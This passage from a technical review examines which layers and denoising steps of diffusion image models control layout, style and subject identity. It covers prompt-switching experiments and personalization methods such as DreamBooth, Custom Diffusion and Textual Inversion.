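The location of layer 4 is surprising. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) describes the decoder as 12 sub-blocks, in four blocks of three. Tumanyan and colleagues' highest layer number is 11, so they apparently counted from zero. Layers 0 to 2 work on the 8-by-8 grid and have no cross-attention, which makes layer 4 the second one on the 16-by-16 grid. Its cross-attention layer is number 8 in the whole U-Net, which is where LocoGen's style window starts if LocoGen numbers these layers in the order they run. The features that best carry the arrangement of body parts would then come just before the cross-attention layer that brings in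 a painter's style. Layout and style can depend on different operations within one block, so calling the whole block a "style block" or a "layout block" can be misleading.

### Where the separation breaks down

The simplest failures involve colour, because it belongs to both style and identity. B-LoRA usually assigns an object's colour to the style correction, so a ginger cat given a new style may lose its colour and no longer look like the same cat. Frenkel and colleagues suggest keeping the cat's own style correction at 40–50% strength when describing the new style in words. Objects in the background of a style reference can also end up in the style correction, and block 4 can't fully capture scenes with many elements. For such scenes, results were best when block 4 received a prompt about the content alone and all the other blocks received a prompt about both content and style. Results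 were worse when the other blocks received a prompt about the style alone, which suggests that they also contribute to the content.

*UnZipLoRA* (2024) found the two-block split too coarse for a related reason. Given one stylized picture, B-LoRA could not recover what the subject looks like without the style. *UnZipLoRA* uses more blocks and divides the upward half of XL more finely between subject and style. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) tries to divide content itself. It changes "a plain background" to "a complex background" in one XL block at a time, checking whether the subject and its surroundings depend on different blocks.

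Some styles also consist partly of shape. A cubist portrait breaks a face into facets and shows it from several sides, so a method that copies only colour and texture will miss much of what makes it cubist. Wang and colleagues found that their style block alone did not reliably transfer the round outline of a paper-cut or the stance of animals standing like people. They recommend adding the layout block for such references, at the risk of leaking content. Whether style and layout have been separated in these cases depends on whether the outline counts as style, which cannot be decided by measuring the blocks.

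Embroidery presents a different difficulty because it has little to do with colour and the stitches follow the shapes of the design. *One-shot Embroidery Customization via Contrastive LoRA Modulation* (2025) reports that no single block of XL captures this style and no single content block reproduces a detailed design. To choose blocks for the style, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each block's self-attention features for a plain design and for its embroidered version. A similarity near 1 means that the block hardly responds to the embroidery. Their test suggests that the right blocks have to be found for each kind of style, and that a block found with watercolours and oil paintings may be the wrong one for embroidery.

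*Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) most directly challenges InstantStyle's choice of block. Its method, ProStyle, sends style mainly to the 20 layers of XL's lowest-resolution downward stage (layers 4 to 23 in the table), which include all of InstantStyle's layout block. The other 50 layers, including the style block, receive the reference at a strength of 0.01. On the paper's benchmark, InstantStyle scored 0.432 for style similarity and 0.243 for agreement with the prompt, and ProStyle followed the prompt better. Feeding style through the supposed layout block therefore doesn't necessarily make a model ignore its prompt.

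Wang and colleagues may still have identified the blocks correctly, because the two methods deliver the reference differently. IP-Adapter computes attention to the text and to the reference separately and adds the results. ProStyle puts the keys of both into one softmax, so the more attention a position gives to the words, the less it gives to the reference. A block that copies composition from a reference in IP-Adapter may therefore take mostly colours from it in ProStyle.

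Other recent methods rely more on training to separate content from style. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) learns the content correction first and then trains the style correction with the content fixed, which makes the style correction less likely to relearn the objects. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) assigns content and style to separate sets of layers and uses markers in the prompt to decide which set to train. A clean separation from such methods is weak evidence about the original model, because a network can learn to keep content and style apart in whichever layers the researcher assigns to them.

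## Changing or removing the prompt partway through denoising

Most of the experiments on layers intervene at every denoising step. But the same layer may affect the layout at one step and the brushwork at another, so a concept can be localized to particular steps as well as to parts of the network. Researchers look for those steps by changing the prompt during only part of the denoising process.

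### Switching from one prompt to another

Suppose a model takes 50 steps, and an experimenter gives it prompt A, "a brown dog on a beach", for the first $k$ steps and prompt B, "a white cat on a beach", for the rest. If $k$ is 0, the picture shows a white cat, and if $k$ is 50, it shows a brown dog. At $k=15$ it might show a white cat in the pose the dog would have had. The first 15 steps would have fixed the pose but left the species and colour open. Repeating this for every $k$ and many starting noises shows how late the prompt can be switched and still change each feature.

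Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022), in *eDiff-I*, switched prompts partway through denoising, using one pair of prompts. Using the second prompt for only the last 7% of steps changed nothing visible. Using it for the last 30% replaced the first prompt's lemur and cards with the second's lion and honey, though the picture still showed the influence of both prompts. Using it for the last 60% overrode the first prompt. They concluded that the model relies on the text early in denoising and makes almost no use of it at the end. They therefore trained separate networks for different noise levels, so the weights in their own system also change during denoising.

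*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) measures how late in denoising a prompt switch can still add a concept to an image. The researchers switched from a prompt describing a scene, such as "a realistic photo of a person", to one that added a single concept, such as "old", and used a vision-language model to check whether the concept appeared in the final picture. They tested about 800 descriptions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1 dev. Style, colour, weather, season and time of day had to be added early, after which success rates fell steeply. Age and gender could still change in the middle of denoising. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added especially early. Concepts became fixed earlier in models trained with rectified flow, a newer method behind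 Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, than in the older diffusion models.

Percentages of steps are only roughly comparable between models, because the amount of noise left after, say, 40% of the steps depends on the sampler and noise schedule.

### Dropping the prompt after the early steps

Yi and colleagues used the prompt for the first part of denoising and then continued without the text-conditioned pass. Guidance needs two passes at each step, so dropping one of them in the last 30 of 50 steps removes 30% of the passes. They did this for 30,000 captions with the DDIM sampler (CLIP-Scores are multiplied by 100):

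| Final steps without the prompt | Time saved in SD 1.5 | SD 1.5: similarity to the usual picture | SD 1.5: CLIP-Score | PixArt-α: similarity to the usual picture | PixArt-α: CLIP-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.000 | 31.0 | 1.000 | 28.2 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.996 | 30.9 | 0.935 | 25.7 |
| 30 | 27% | 0.971 | 30.5 | 0.744 | 19.6 |
| 40 | 35% | 0.838 | 28.2 | 0.643 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 48% | 0.539 | 16.7 | 0.522 | 14.6 |

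Removing the prompt after 20 steps changed Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures little, but PixArt-α's pictures lost much of the prompt's content. With a sampler other than DDIM, removing the prompt after ten of 25 steps lowered PixArt-α's CLIP-Score only from 30.7 to 29.4. DDIM also gave PixArt-α worse pictures when the prompt was kept throughout, so the sampler may explain more of the failure than the architecture does.

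Yi and colleagues also withheld the prompt at first and supplied it later. They concluded that a prompt loses its influence if it is absent from the early steps. But they measured how closely each image resembled the one the prompt normally produces, so a different image of a blue bird would count as a loss of influence even if it still matched the prompt.

Their explanation for the prompt's early influence starts from Bayes' rule. For a latent $z_t$ and a prompt $c$,

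$$\nabla \log p_t(z_t\mid c)=\nabla \log p_t(z_t)+\nabla \log p_t(c\mid z_t).$$

The first term on the right points toward more realistic pictures, and the second points toward pictures that fit the prompt better. Guidance estimates the second term from the difference between its two passes. Yi and colleagues found that this difference shrinks during denoising, as one would expect if a picture that already fits the prompt needs little correction.

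A new prompt should make the difference large again. The old prompt can therefore be unnecessary after step 20 even though a different one could still change the picture, as the lion did. Removing a prompt only tests whether it is still needed, so testing whether the model can still respond to a new one requires switching prompts.

When Yi and colleagues swapped end-of-sequence tokens for only the early steps and then restored the originals, the swap kept nearly all of its effect. In *eDiff-I*, by contrast, the later prompt overrode the one used for the first 40% of steps. The cause of this disagreement is unclear because the models differ in their text encoders and noise schedules, and *eDiff-I* shows only one pair of prompts.

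### Why shapes come before details

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a word's cross-attention map can already have the outline of the final object after ten of 50 steps. Yi and colleagues explain this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad waves that make up large areas and overall shapes, and high frequencies are fine ripples that make up texture and sharp edges. Because the transform is linear, the noisy latent at frequency $(u,v)$ is

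$$F_{z_t}(u,v)=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,F_{z_0}(u,v)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,F_{\epsilon}(u,v).$$

Gaussian noise is about equally strong at every frequency, with $|F_\epsilon(u,v)|^2$ on the order of $1/(MN)$ on a grid of $M$ by $N$ positions. Natural images are much stronger at low frequencies, and their spectra decay as a power law according to *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024). A small amount of noise therefore hides the weak high frequencies, while the strong low frequencies remain detectable until the image is almost entirely noise. Denoising recovers the low frequencies first and the high frequencies last.

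For example, suppose a low-frequency component of the clean latent is $r=10$ times as strong as the noise at the same frequency, and a high-frequency component is only $r=0.5$ times as strong. Signal and noise are equally strong when $\alpha_t=1/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.0099 for the first component and 0.8 for the second. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, a 50-step run reaches these values at about steps 4 and 42.

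Yi and colleagues place more emphasis on the factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which shrinks the picture as noise increases. That factor is the same for every frequency, so it cannot explain the order by itself. The frequency components differ in how strong they are compared with the noise.

Newer transformers also form the overall structure first. *AReA* (2026), a method for reducing the computation needed for high-resolution generation, forms the global structure in one phase and restricts attention to local windows in the next. In FLUX.1, switching phases was most reliable at a noise level of 0.89, where 1 is pure noise. For Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4, *AReA* uses values between 0.86 and 0.94.

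### Sudden commitment

Some features change gradually with the noise level, but others become fixed within a few steps. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to pictures and had a model without prompts denoise them again. With little noise, only details changed. Near the middle of the noising process, the class changed abruptly, and a leopard came back as another animal. But a wolf made from the leopard had similar eyes, nose and ears, and a butterfly made from it had the leopard's black spots. Small features can therefore outlast the class, which we would not expect from the frequency explanation alone. Sclocchi and colleagues instead model a picture as a tree, in which the class determines large parts and these determine smaller ones. In a very deep tree, the chance of recovering the class drops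 suddenly at one noise level, while low-level features change smoothly.

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, prove a related result for data that fall into separate groups. In the simplest case, every group has a spread of 1. Adding noise for a time $t$ shrinks the distance between two groups' centres by a factor of $e^{-t}$ but leaves the spread unchanged, so groups a distance $\Delta$ apart merge at roughly $t=\ln\Delta$. If two breeds of cat are 200 apart and cats are 30,000 away from cars, the breeds merge at about 5.3, and cats and cars at about 10.3. If an experimenter adds noise to an image of a cat for a time well between these values and then removes it, the result is still a cat but may be of either breed. Generation starts from high noise, so it determines that the image is a cat before it determines the breed.

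They looked for such windows in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 250 pictures of cars and a 500-step schedule. The background mostly changed when they raised the noise from 480 to 490 steps, and the car's size between 470 and 490. Colour changed less abruptly, between 450 and 470. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so all three features are set in roughly the first 50 denoising steps, with colour last. For portraits of laboratory technicians on a 100-step schedule, agreement with the original gender fell from over 80% to about 50% as the noise increased from 80 to 84 steps. Gender is therefore set after 16 to 20 denoising steps.

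Sammani and colleagues found a later deadline for gender than Li and Chen did, but the two studies asked different questions. Li and Chen measured when the model makes a choice that the prompt leaves open, and a new prompt that names a gender may still overturn it. Li and Chen's theory also requires clearly separate groups, so it does not cover continuous features such as height.

### Separate prompts for steps and layers

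In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) divided the denoising process of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into ten equal stages, each with its own prompt. In one example, they added the word "yarn" to the prompt for a picture of a sphere at different stages. Adding it in the first 20% of steps changed the background but not the sphere. Adding it in the next 20% blurred the sphere's outline, between 40% and 80% it made the texture more distinct, and in the last 20% it gave the surface a woollen look. From such examples they concluded that the model forms layout first, then content, then material and style. The latent has the same size at every step, so this order cannot come from a change in resolution.

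*ProSpect* also learned ten word vectors from a single photograph, one for each stage. The early vectors mostly captured pose and shape, and the later ones captured details such as feathers. A user can replace only some of the vectors, for example to put a teapot's material on a snail. For transferring materials, the 66 participants in a study preferred *ProSpect* to DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method (66% to 34%). The study compared two whole methods and did not test where the stages begin and end.

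Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, varied the prompt by step and by layer together. They grouped Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers, counted from one, into coarse layers (6–9), moderate layers (3–5 and 10–13) and fine layers (1–2 and 14–16). One picture received these prompts:

| Layers | First 20% of steps | 20–40% | 40–80% | Last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
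| Coarse | green standing cow | green sitting cat | green sitting cat | green sitting cow |
| Moderate | red sitting lizard, oil painting | red sitting lizard, oil painting | white sitting lizard, graffiti | white sitting lizard, graffiti |
| Fine | blue sitting lizard, graffiti | blue sitting lizard, graffiti | blue sitting lizard, graffiti | blue sitting lizard, graffiti |

The model generated an oil painting of a standing red cat. The posture therefore came from the coarse layers in the first stage, and the species from the same layers in the middle stages. Colour and style came from the moderate layers in the first 40% of steps.

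If this pattern holds more widely, a study that swaps the prompt at every step would show that the coarse layers control both posture and species, but not that they do so at different times. A study that varies only the steps would fail to separate layout from colour, because both settle early but in different layers. In editing, a change to a layer's $W_K$ and $W_V$ acts at every step, so an edit meant to replace an object could also disturb the layout. Using the edited weights only in the middle steps might avoid this.

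The evidence is example pictures without scores, and it only partly matches the layer studies. If LocoGen counts layers from zero, its two style layers are the ninth and tenth, which fall on either side of the boundary between coarse and moderate.

Changing the prompt between steps can also improve images from newer models. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes networks trained to choose the prompt at each step for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, this worked better than rewriting the prompt once and using it for every step. In both models, the networks chose longer prompts at later steps. This fits the idea that details form later in denoising, though a prompt's length is weak evidence of its effect.

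### Steering composition and style at different steps

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) changed activations in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping the prompt fixed. They first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. They labelled each direction with the objects that tend to appear where it is active. To put a dog in the top left quarter of a picture, they added the directions for "dog" there and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added one direction everywhere.

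| When they intervened | Object in the intended quarter | Picture closer to the target concept | Average gain in CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (first 40% of denoising) | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle (next 40%) | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Late (last 20%) | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

The object would land in the correct quarter 25% of the time by chance, so the layout could change early but hardly at all later. However, the early push was ten times as strong as the middle one (4,000 versus 400), which might explain the difference. The late push also failed at a strength of 1,000, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

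The style scores also need careful interpretation because any rise in CLIP similarity counted as a success. The 78% success rate for late interventions is therefore compatible with the minor texture changes that Tinaz and colleagues describe. Early interventions mostly changed the composition without adding the style. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each stage and matched directions between stages by comparing their labels, so the early "cartoon" direction may have been a poor match for the middle one.

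### When the model settles a style

These studies place style almost everywhere in the denoising process:

| Study | What counted as style | Test | When it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Monet | Removing his name | 50–80% of the way through |
| Zhang and colleagues | Picasso | Removing his name | First half |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Oil painting or graffiti | Changing the prompt by layer and stage | First 40% |
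| Tinaz and colleagues | Cartoon, painting, and sea and sand | Adding a direction in the middle block | Middle |
| Sammani and colleagues | Sketch, painting or realistic picture | Switching to a prompt with the style | Early |

Much of the disagreement arises because "style" can refer to texture, shape, or colour and contrast. Monet's brushstrokes are fine texture, and they disappeared when Zhang and colleagues removed his name from the later steps. Removing it from the first half changed the content but left the style. Picasso's style depends more on shape, which could explain why it disappeared when his name was missing from the first half but survived when the name was missing later. Turning a photo into a sketch changes colour and contrast across the whole picture, so the frequency explanation would predict an early deadline.

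The tests also measure different things, so they can give different timings for the same style. Suppose a cartoon look needs the right input from step 11 to step 30. In Sammani and colleagues' method, switching the prompt at step 11 and keeping the new one until the end would succeed, but switching at step 25 would fail, so the method would give an early deadline. In Tinaz and colleagues' method, intervening only in the first ten steps would fail, but intervening from step 11 to step 30 would succeed, so the method would place the style in the middle.

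The choice of layers may explain why Agarwal and colleagues could set an oil-painting style in the first 40% of steps when Tinaz and colleagues could not set a style that early. Tinaz and colleagues intervened only in the middle block, one of the coarse layers that Agarwal and colleagues link to layout in the early steps. That would also explain why intervening there early changed the composition instead of the style.

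Style transfer from an existing picture involves a related trade-off. *TRACE* (2026) adds noise up to a level of 0.7 before applying the new style. Starting with more noise risks changing the layout or the object, while much less noise limits how far the style can change.

### Models that use only a few steps

Many fast image generators are distilled student models, trained to do in one to four steps what a teacher model does in dozens. With four steps, the prompt can change only three times, and the student's first step covers much of the noise range in which the teacher determines the layout.

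*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes using the original model (the teacher) for the first step or first few steps and the distilled model (the student) for the rest, because early steps seem to determine how much the compositions vary. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) tests this with a four-step version of the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3. Replacing only the student's first step with the teacher's steps over the same noise range raised a measure of diversity between pictures from 0.214 to 0.312, which was 91% of the gain available from replacing steps. Diversity rose for 98 of 100 prompts. The student's last three steps could therefore produce varied pictures when the first step gave them varied starting points.

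When SDXL-Turbo makes a picture in a single step, the prompt cannot change partway through. If a layer controls posture early and species later in a 50-step model, its counterpart in a one-step student may have to do both at once. A layer's role in a student is therefore weak evidence about its role at any particular step of the teacher.

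## Fine-tuning on a new subject as evidence of where subjects are stored

Most of the experiments so far examine concepts a model already has, whereas personalization adds a new one. A user usually supplies three to five photographs of a particular dog or face, and a short training run links the subject to a new name. The user can then ask for the same dog on a beach or in a watercolour.

Personalization methods differ in which parameters they train, so each one also tests where a new subject can be stored. If training changes only one part of the model and the model can still generate a particular dog correctly, that part can hold whatever the model needed to learn about the dog. But the breeds and celebrities from the original training may be stored elsewhere.

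### A new word or new weights

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, confined the new subject to a single vector. Their method, Textual Inversion, adds one invented word to the vocabulary and trains only its word embedding $v$. All the existing weights $\theta$ stay frozen. Training minimizes the usual denoising error over the photographs:

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(v),t)\rVert^2$$

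$c(v)$ stands for the token vectors of a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the new word. Learning $v$ in LDM, the forerunner of Stable Diffusion, took 5,000 steps and about two hours. The new word captured details that people's written descriptions missed, such as a teapot's colour pattern, though Gal and colleagues picked their examples by hand from 16 candidates. The generated images often got precise shapes wrong. Using two or three vectors for the subject instead of one left the likeness about the same and made the subject harder to place in new scenes.

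In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) instead trained every layer of the denoising network, which they found gave the best likeness. Their prompts have the form "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token. A second term in the training objective uses about 1,000 images that the original model generated for "a dog", to keep the fine-tuned model from making every dog look like the new subject.

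DreamBooth in Stable Diffusion scored 0.668 for likeness across 30 subjects, measured as DINO similarity to photographs of them. Textual Inversion scored 0.569, and real photographs scored 0.774. Participants in a user study judged DreamBooth's picture closer to the subject in 68% of comparisons and Textual Inversion's closer in 22%. Capturing some details of a subject therefore seems to require changing the model's weights, or at least learning more than one new vector.

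Ruiz and colleagues trained Google's Imagen on five subjects with the right class noun, a wrong one or none. Likeness to the subject was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical. The new subject therefore depended heavily on what the model had already learned, even though training could change every weight. Training on "a [V] dog" probably adds mostly what distinguishes this dog from other dogs, while the existing network supplies fur, legs and the way a dog sits. If so, the changes to the weights hold only a small part of what the model uses to draw the subject.

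### The weights that move most

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, looked for a small set of weights that would be enough. They first trained the whole U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a new concept and measured how far each layer $l$ had moved, relative to its original size:

$$\Delta_l=\frac{\lVert\theta_l'-\theta_l\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}$$

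Kumari and colleagues then averaged this over cross-attention layers, self-attention layers and everything else. The cross-attention layers changed much more than the other two groups, although they contain only 5% of the parameters. The published plot is for a "moongate", a circular garden gate, and they report similar plots for their other concepts.

Their method, Custom Diffusion, therefore trains only $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers, about 3% of the model's weights, together with a new word vector. They compared it with the same recipe applied to the whole U-Net. Alignment in this table is a rescaled or raw CLIP similarity, and a lower KID (here multiplied by 1,000) means less overfitting to the photographs:

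| Method | What training changes | Alignment with the prompt | Alignment with the photographs | KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | One word vector | 0.670 | 0.827 | 22.27 |
| DreamBooth | Whole U-Net | 0.781 | 0.776 | 32.53 |
| Custom Diffusion, full training | Whole U-Net and word vector | 0.795 | 0.748 | 19.27 |
| Custom Diffusion | $W_K$, $W_V$ and word vector | 0.795 | 0.775 | 20.96 |

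After restricted training, the model followed prompts as well as it did after full training, and its pictures were a slightly better likeness of the subject. People preferred them to pictures from full training in 55% of comparisons for following the prompt and 54% for likeness, give or take about 2.5 points. So the other 97% of the weights did not have to change for the model to learn these subjects. But the matrices did not store the whole subject, since average likeness fell from 0.774 to 0.733 when Kumari and colleagues kept the word vector fixed.

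Textual Inversion has the best likeness score in the table, but users in Ruiz and colleagues' study clearly preferred DreamBooth. The metric may explain much of this discrepancy. A picture that repeats the photographs and ignores the rest of the prompt scores high on CLIP similarity, and Textual Inversion tends to produce such pictures. One reason, seen in its attention maps, is that the new word can draw attention from the whole image and leave little for the other words.

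### Why a large change need not mean storage

Kumari and colleagues concluded that cross-attention plays a significant role during fine-tuning, which is a weaker claim than saying that subjects are stored there. Researchers have since used the finding mainly to decide what to train. For example, *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) cites it as a reason to train only the cross-attention layers.

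$\Delta_l$ can be misleading because it divides by the size of the original weights. Adam, a common optimizer for this kind of training, moves most weights by roughly similar amounts at each step. Suppose every weight in two layers moves by 0.001, and a typical weight is 0.02 in one layer and 0.05 in the other. The relative changes are then 5% and 2%, although training moved both layers equally far. Reporting the absolute change alongside the relative one would reveal the discrepancy.

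A layer may also change little during fine-tuning because it already does what the new subject requires. *Upcycling Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Multi-Task Capabilities* (2025) states the usual premise that parameters which change a lot are more relevant to a task, but adds that those which barely change may be either unimportant or already well suited to it. If some layer holds the general knowledge of how to draw dogs, it might hardly change when the model learns one more dog, and the plot of weight changes would then be lowest at the layer where dogs are stored.

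The training task also favours cross-attention. Only the new name specifies which dog to draw, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the only U-Net weights that act directly on the prompt's vectors. Training would therefore tend to change them whether or not they store the dog's appearance. When *Upcycling* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL for other tasks (image editing, super-resolution and filling in missing regions), training the feed-forward layers worked better than training other components.

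Comparing final scores avoids the problems with $\Delta_l$ but depends on the training settings. *Preserve and Personalize* (2025) lowered DreamBooth's learning rate from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ without changing which weights it trained. CLIP likeness fell from 0.788 to 0.770, and agreement with the prompt rose from 0.279 to 0.310. The gap in likeness between Custom Diffusion and its full version is 0.027, not much larger than this drop of 0.018, so full training may just have needed other settings.

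### Different work for keys and values

*Textual Localization* (2024) measured the change in each cross-attention matrix separately, using six subjects. $W_V$ changed the most, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ changed less. This fits the attention formula, in which image positions receive a word's values, and the word's keys only affect how much they receive.

Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, turned this into an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In their method, Perfusion, a teddy bear called Hugsy gets the same keys as the ordinary word "teddy" but has its own learned values. For a token vector $e$, the edited matrix computes

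$$h=W e^{\perp}+g(e)\,o_*,$$

where $e^{\perp}$ is $e$ without the component that represents Hugsy, $o_*$ is the output chosen for Hugsy, and the gate $g(e)$ is near 1 only when $e$ contains enough of that component. In $W_K$, $o_*$ is the key for "teddy" and stays fixed. In $W_V$, training sets $o_*$. The gate matters because the text encoder spreads information about Hugsy to other words in the prompt.

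Perfusion stores each subject in about 100 KB. The learned values are one vector per cross-attention layer, or 12,480 numbers across the 16 layers. Locking the keys made pictures follow the prompt better with little loss of likeness to the subject. Raters ranked three methods from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), and the average ranks were 2.18 for Perfusion, 2.06 for Custom Diffusion and 1.75 for DreamBooth.

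However, keys and values don't completely separate place from appearance. The pictures matched the photographs' poses and appearance more closely when the keys were trained. With locked keys, one cat toy looked more and more like a generic toy as training went on. Tewel and colleagues suggest that the values were adapting to fit the locked keys. *ConceptSplit* (2025) also supports training only the values, since changing the keys made its attention maps noisy, whether or not the values changed too. These results show which matrix can take on a new subject with the fewest side effects, which is useful for editing, but they don't show where the model stores the subjects it already had.

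### Deleting weights to make a subject appear

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) makes the claim that sounds most like storage. It describes "concept neurons" for individual subjects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, named after cells in the human brain that respond to a particular concept. A neuron in *Cones*, however, is a single weight in an attention layer, and the subject appears when that weight and many others are set to zero.

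Liu and colleagues start from $L$, the DreamBooth training loss for the new subject. Shrinking a weight $\theta$ slightly lowers this loss if

$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}>0.$$

They shrink the weights in small steps, add up this quantity along the way, and delete the weights whose total exceeds a threshold. This removes about 1.3% of the weights in the attention layers they searched. The model then draws the subject in new scenes. It scores 0.725 for likeness and 0.361 for following the prompt, close to Custom Diffusion's 0.722 and 0.352.

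These weights cannot have stored the subject, because the original model was never trained on that particular cat or wooden pot, and because deleting the weights makes the subject appear. The information about the cat is in the list of which weights to delete, which takes up about 1.4 MB. *Cones* is thus a form of fine-tuning that can only change a weight by setting it to zero.

Liu and colleagues also found that the weights deleted for two subjects hardly overlap. In one layer, the sets for the cat and the wooden pot shared 2.42% of their weights. Two random selections of 1.3% of the weights would share about 1% of theirs, so the small overlap is weak evidence that the model stores subjects separately. The additivity result is more informative. Deleting both sets made both subjects appear in one picture, so the two changes interfere little with each other.

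Liu and colleagues searched only key and value matrices because they relied on Kumari and colleagues' finding, so their search can't confirm that subjects are stored there. The layer they show for the overlap is named "attn1", which in the Diffusers library means self-attention, so they apparently searched beyond the layers that Kumari and colleagues singled out.

### Directions that encode identity

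*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) compares the weights of about 65,000 personalized models. The researchers used DreamBooth to teach each copy of a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 a different synthetic face through rank-1 LoRA updates. They then treated each copy's updates as a point in a space of about 100,000 dimensions, which they reduced to 1,000 with principal component analysis.

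Simple linear classifiers could find directions in this space for attributes such as gender or narrow eyes. If $\theta$ is one person's set of corrections and $n$ is such a direction, then

$$\theta_{\text{edit}}=\theta+\alpha n$$

gives a model that draws the same person with that attribute changed. After the change to narrow eyes, similarity to the original face was 0.72, compared with 0.52 when the researchers asked for narrow eyes in the prompt. The space also helps a model learn a face from one photograph. Training restricted to the space gave an identity score of 0.64, against 0.43 for ordinary DreamBooth training on one photograph and 0.69 with several.

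So changes that encode faces have an orderly structure, at least in this model. However, the researchers chose in advance which matrices to train, and the paper says that these were only the query and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. In the 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smallest LoRA corrections to these matrices would contain 49,728 numbers. Including the same matrices in the self-attention layers brings the total to 99,648, which is much closer to the stated 100,000, so the training probably covered both kinds of layer. Each direction also changes all the trained layers. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer one location over another, and corrections to the feed-forward layers might form an equally orderly space.

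### Comparisons of layers since 2025

Newer studies have found several other places where identity can enter the model. *Visual Persona* (2025) gives Stable Diffusion XL extra cross-attention that reads from a photograph of a person. This preserved the person's identity well in the upward blocks, but only weakly in the downward and middle blocks. The two blocks that B-LoRA trains are also in the upward half. *SwiftPie* (2026) copies keys and values from a reference picture into the self-attention layers of a one-step model, which do not read the prompt.

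Shenaj, Errica and Carta (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Created Equal*, learned the rank of each layer's LoRA correction during training, whereas most users set one rank for every layer. A correction's capacity depends on its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change a matrix. Over 29 subjects, the learned ranks in Stable Diffusion XL and KOALA, a smaller model, varied considerably between layers and between subjects. The resulting corrections took 0.40 GB and scored about as well as corrections of rank 512 in every layer, which took up to 2.8 GB. The variation in ranks is hard to reconcile with one fixed site for all subjects, though a high rank only shows where learning a new subject used extra capacity.

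Steering vectors, which add the same constant to a model's activations whatever the input, can reproduce much of a new face in FLUX.1 dev. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained DreamBooth corrections on six fictional people and then tried to imitate them with steering vectors. The vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in facial similarity, compared with 81–91% for LoRA corrections of the same size. They missed fine details such as the painted face of a cat toy. A constant contains little information, so the model must rely mostly on its existing weights to turn it into a face.

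### A route to a subject and the place that holds it

Textual Inversion is the clearest reason not to assume that a model stores subjects in the parameters that fine-tuning changes to add a new one. Training one vector, which has only 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, is enough for the frozen model to draw something close to a teapot it has never seen. The vector must be selecting and combining shapes, colours and textures that the weights can already produce. A change to $W_K$ and $W_V$ could work the same way, by linking a new name to existing abilities elsewhere in the network.

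Textual Inversion gives a poorer likeness, but some of the missing details evidently don't need new weights, because the learned vector already contains them and the rest of the prompt suppresses them. *Decoupled Guidance* (2026) separates the guidance for the subject from the guidance for the rest of the scene. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised Textual Inversion's likeness from 0.663 to 0.808 on a DINO score that ignores the background. Voynov and colleagues also improved the likeness without changing any weights, by learning a separate vector for each cross-attention layer.

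A new subject may not stay where it is meant to be stored. *AlignIT* (2024) found that personalization methods also change the keys and values of other words in the prompt. Textual Inversion does this through the text encoder's self-attention, even though the weights are frozen.

Swapping weights between the original model and one fully fine-tuned with DreamBooth would give stronger evidence of where a new subject is stored. An experimenter could copy only the trained cross-attention weights into the original model and check whether the dog appears, then restore only those weights to their original values in the trained model and check whether it disappears. Repeating both tests for other groups of layers would show which changes are sufficient and which are necessary, whereas $\Delta_l$ measures only their size. Comparisons that train different layers from the start should give each group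 the same number of trainable parameters and its own best learning rate, and should include randomly chosen layers as a control.

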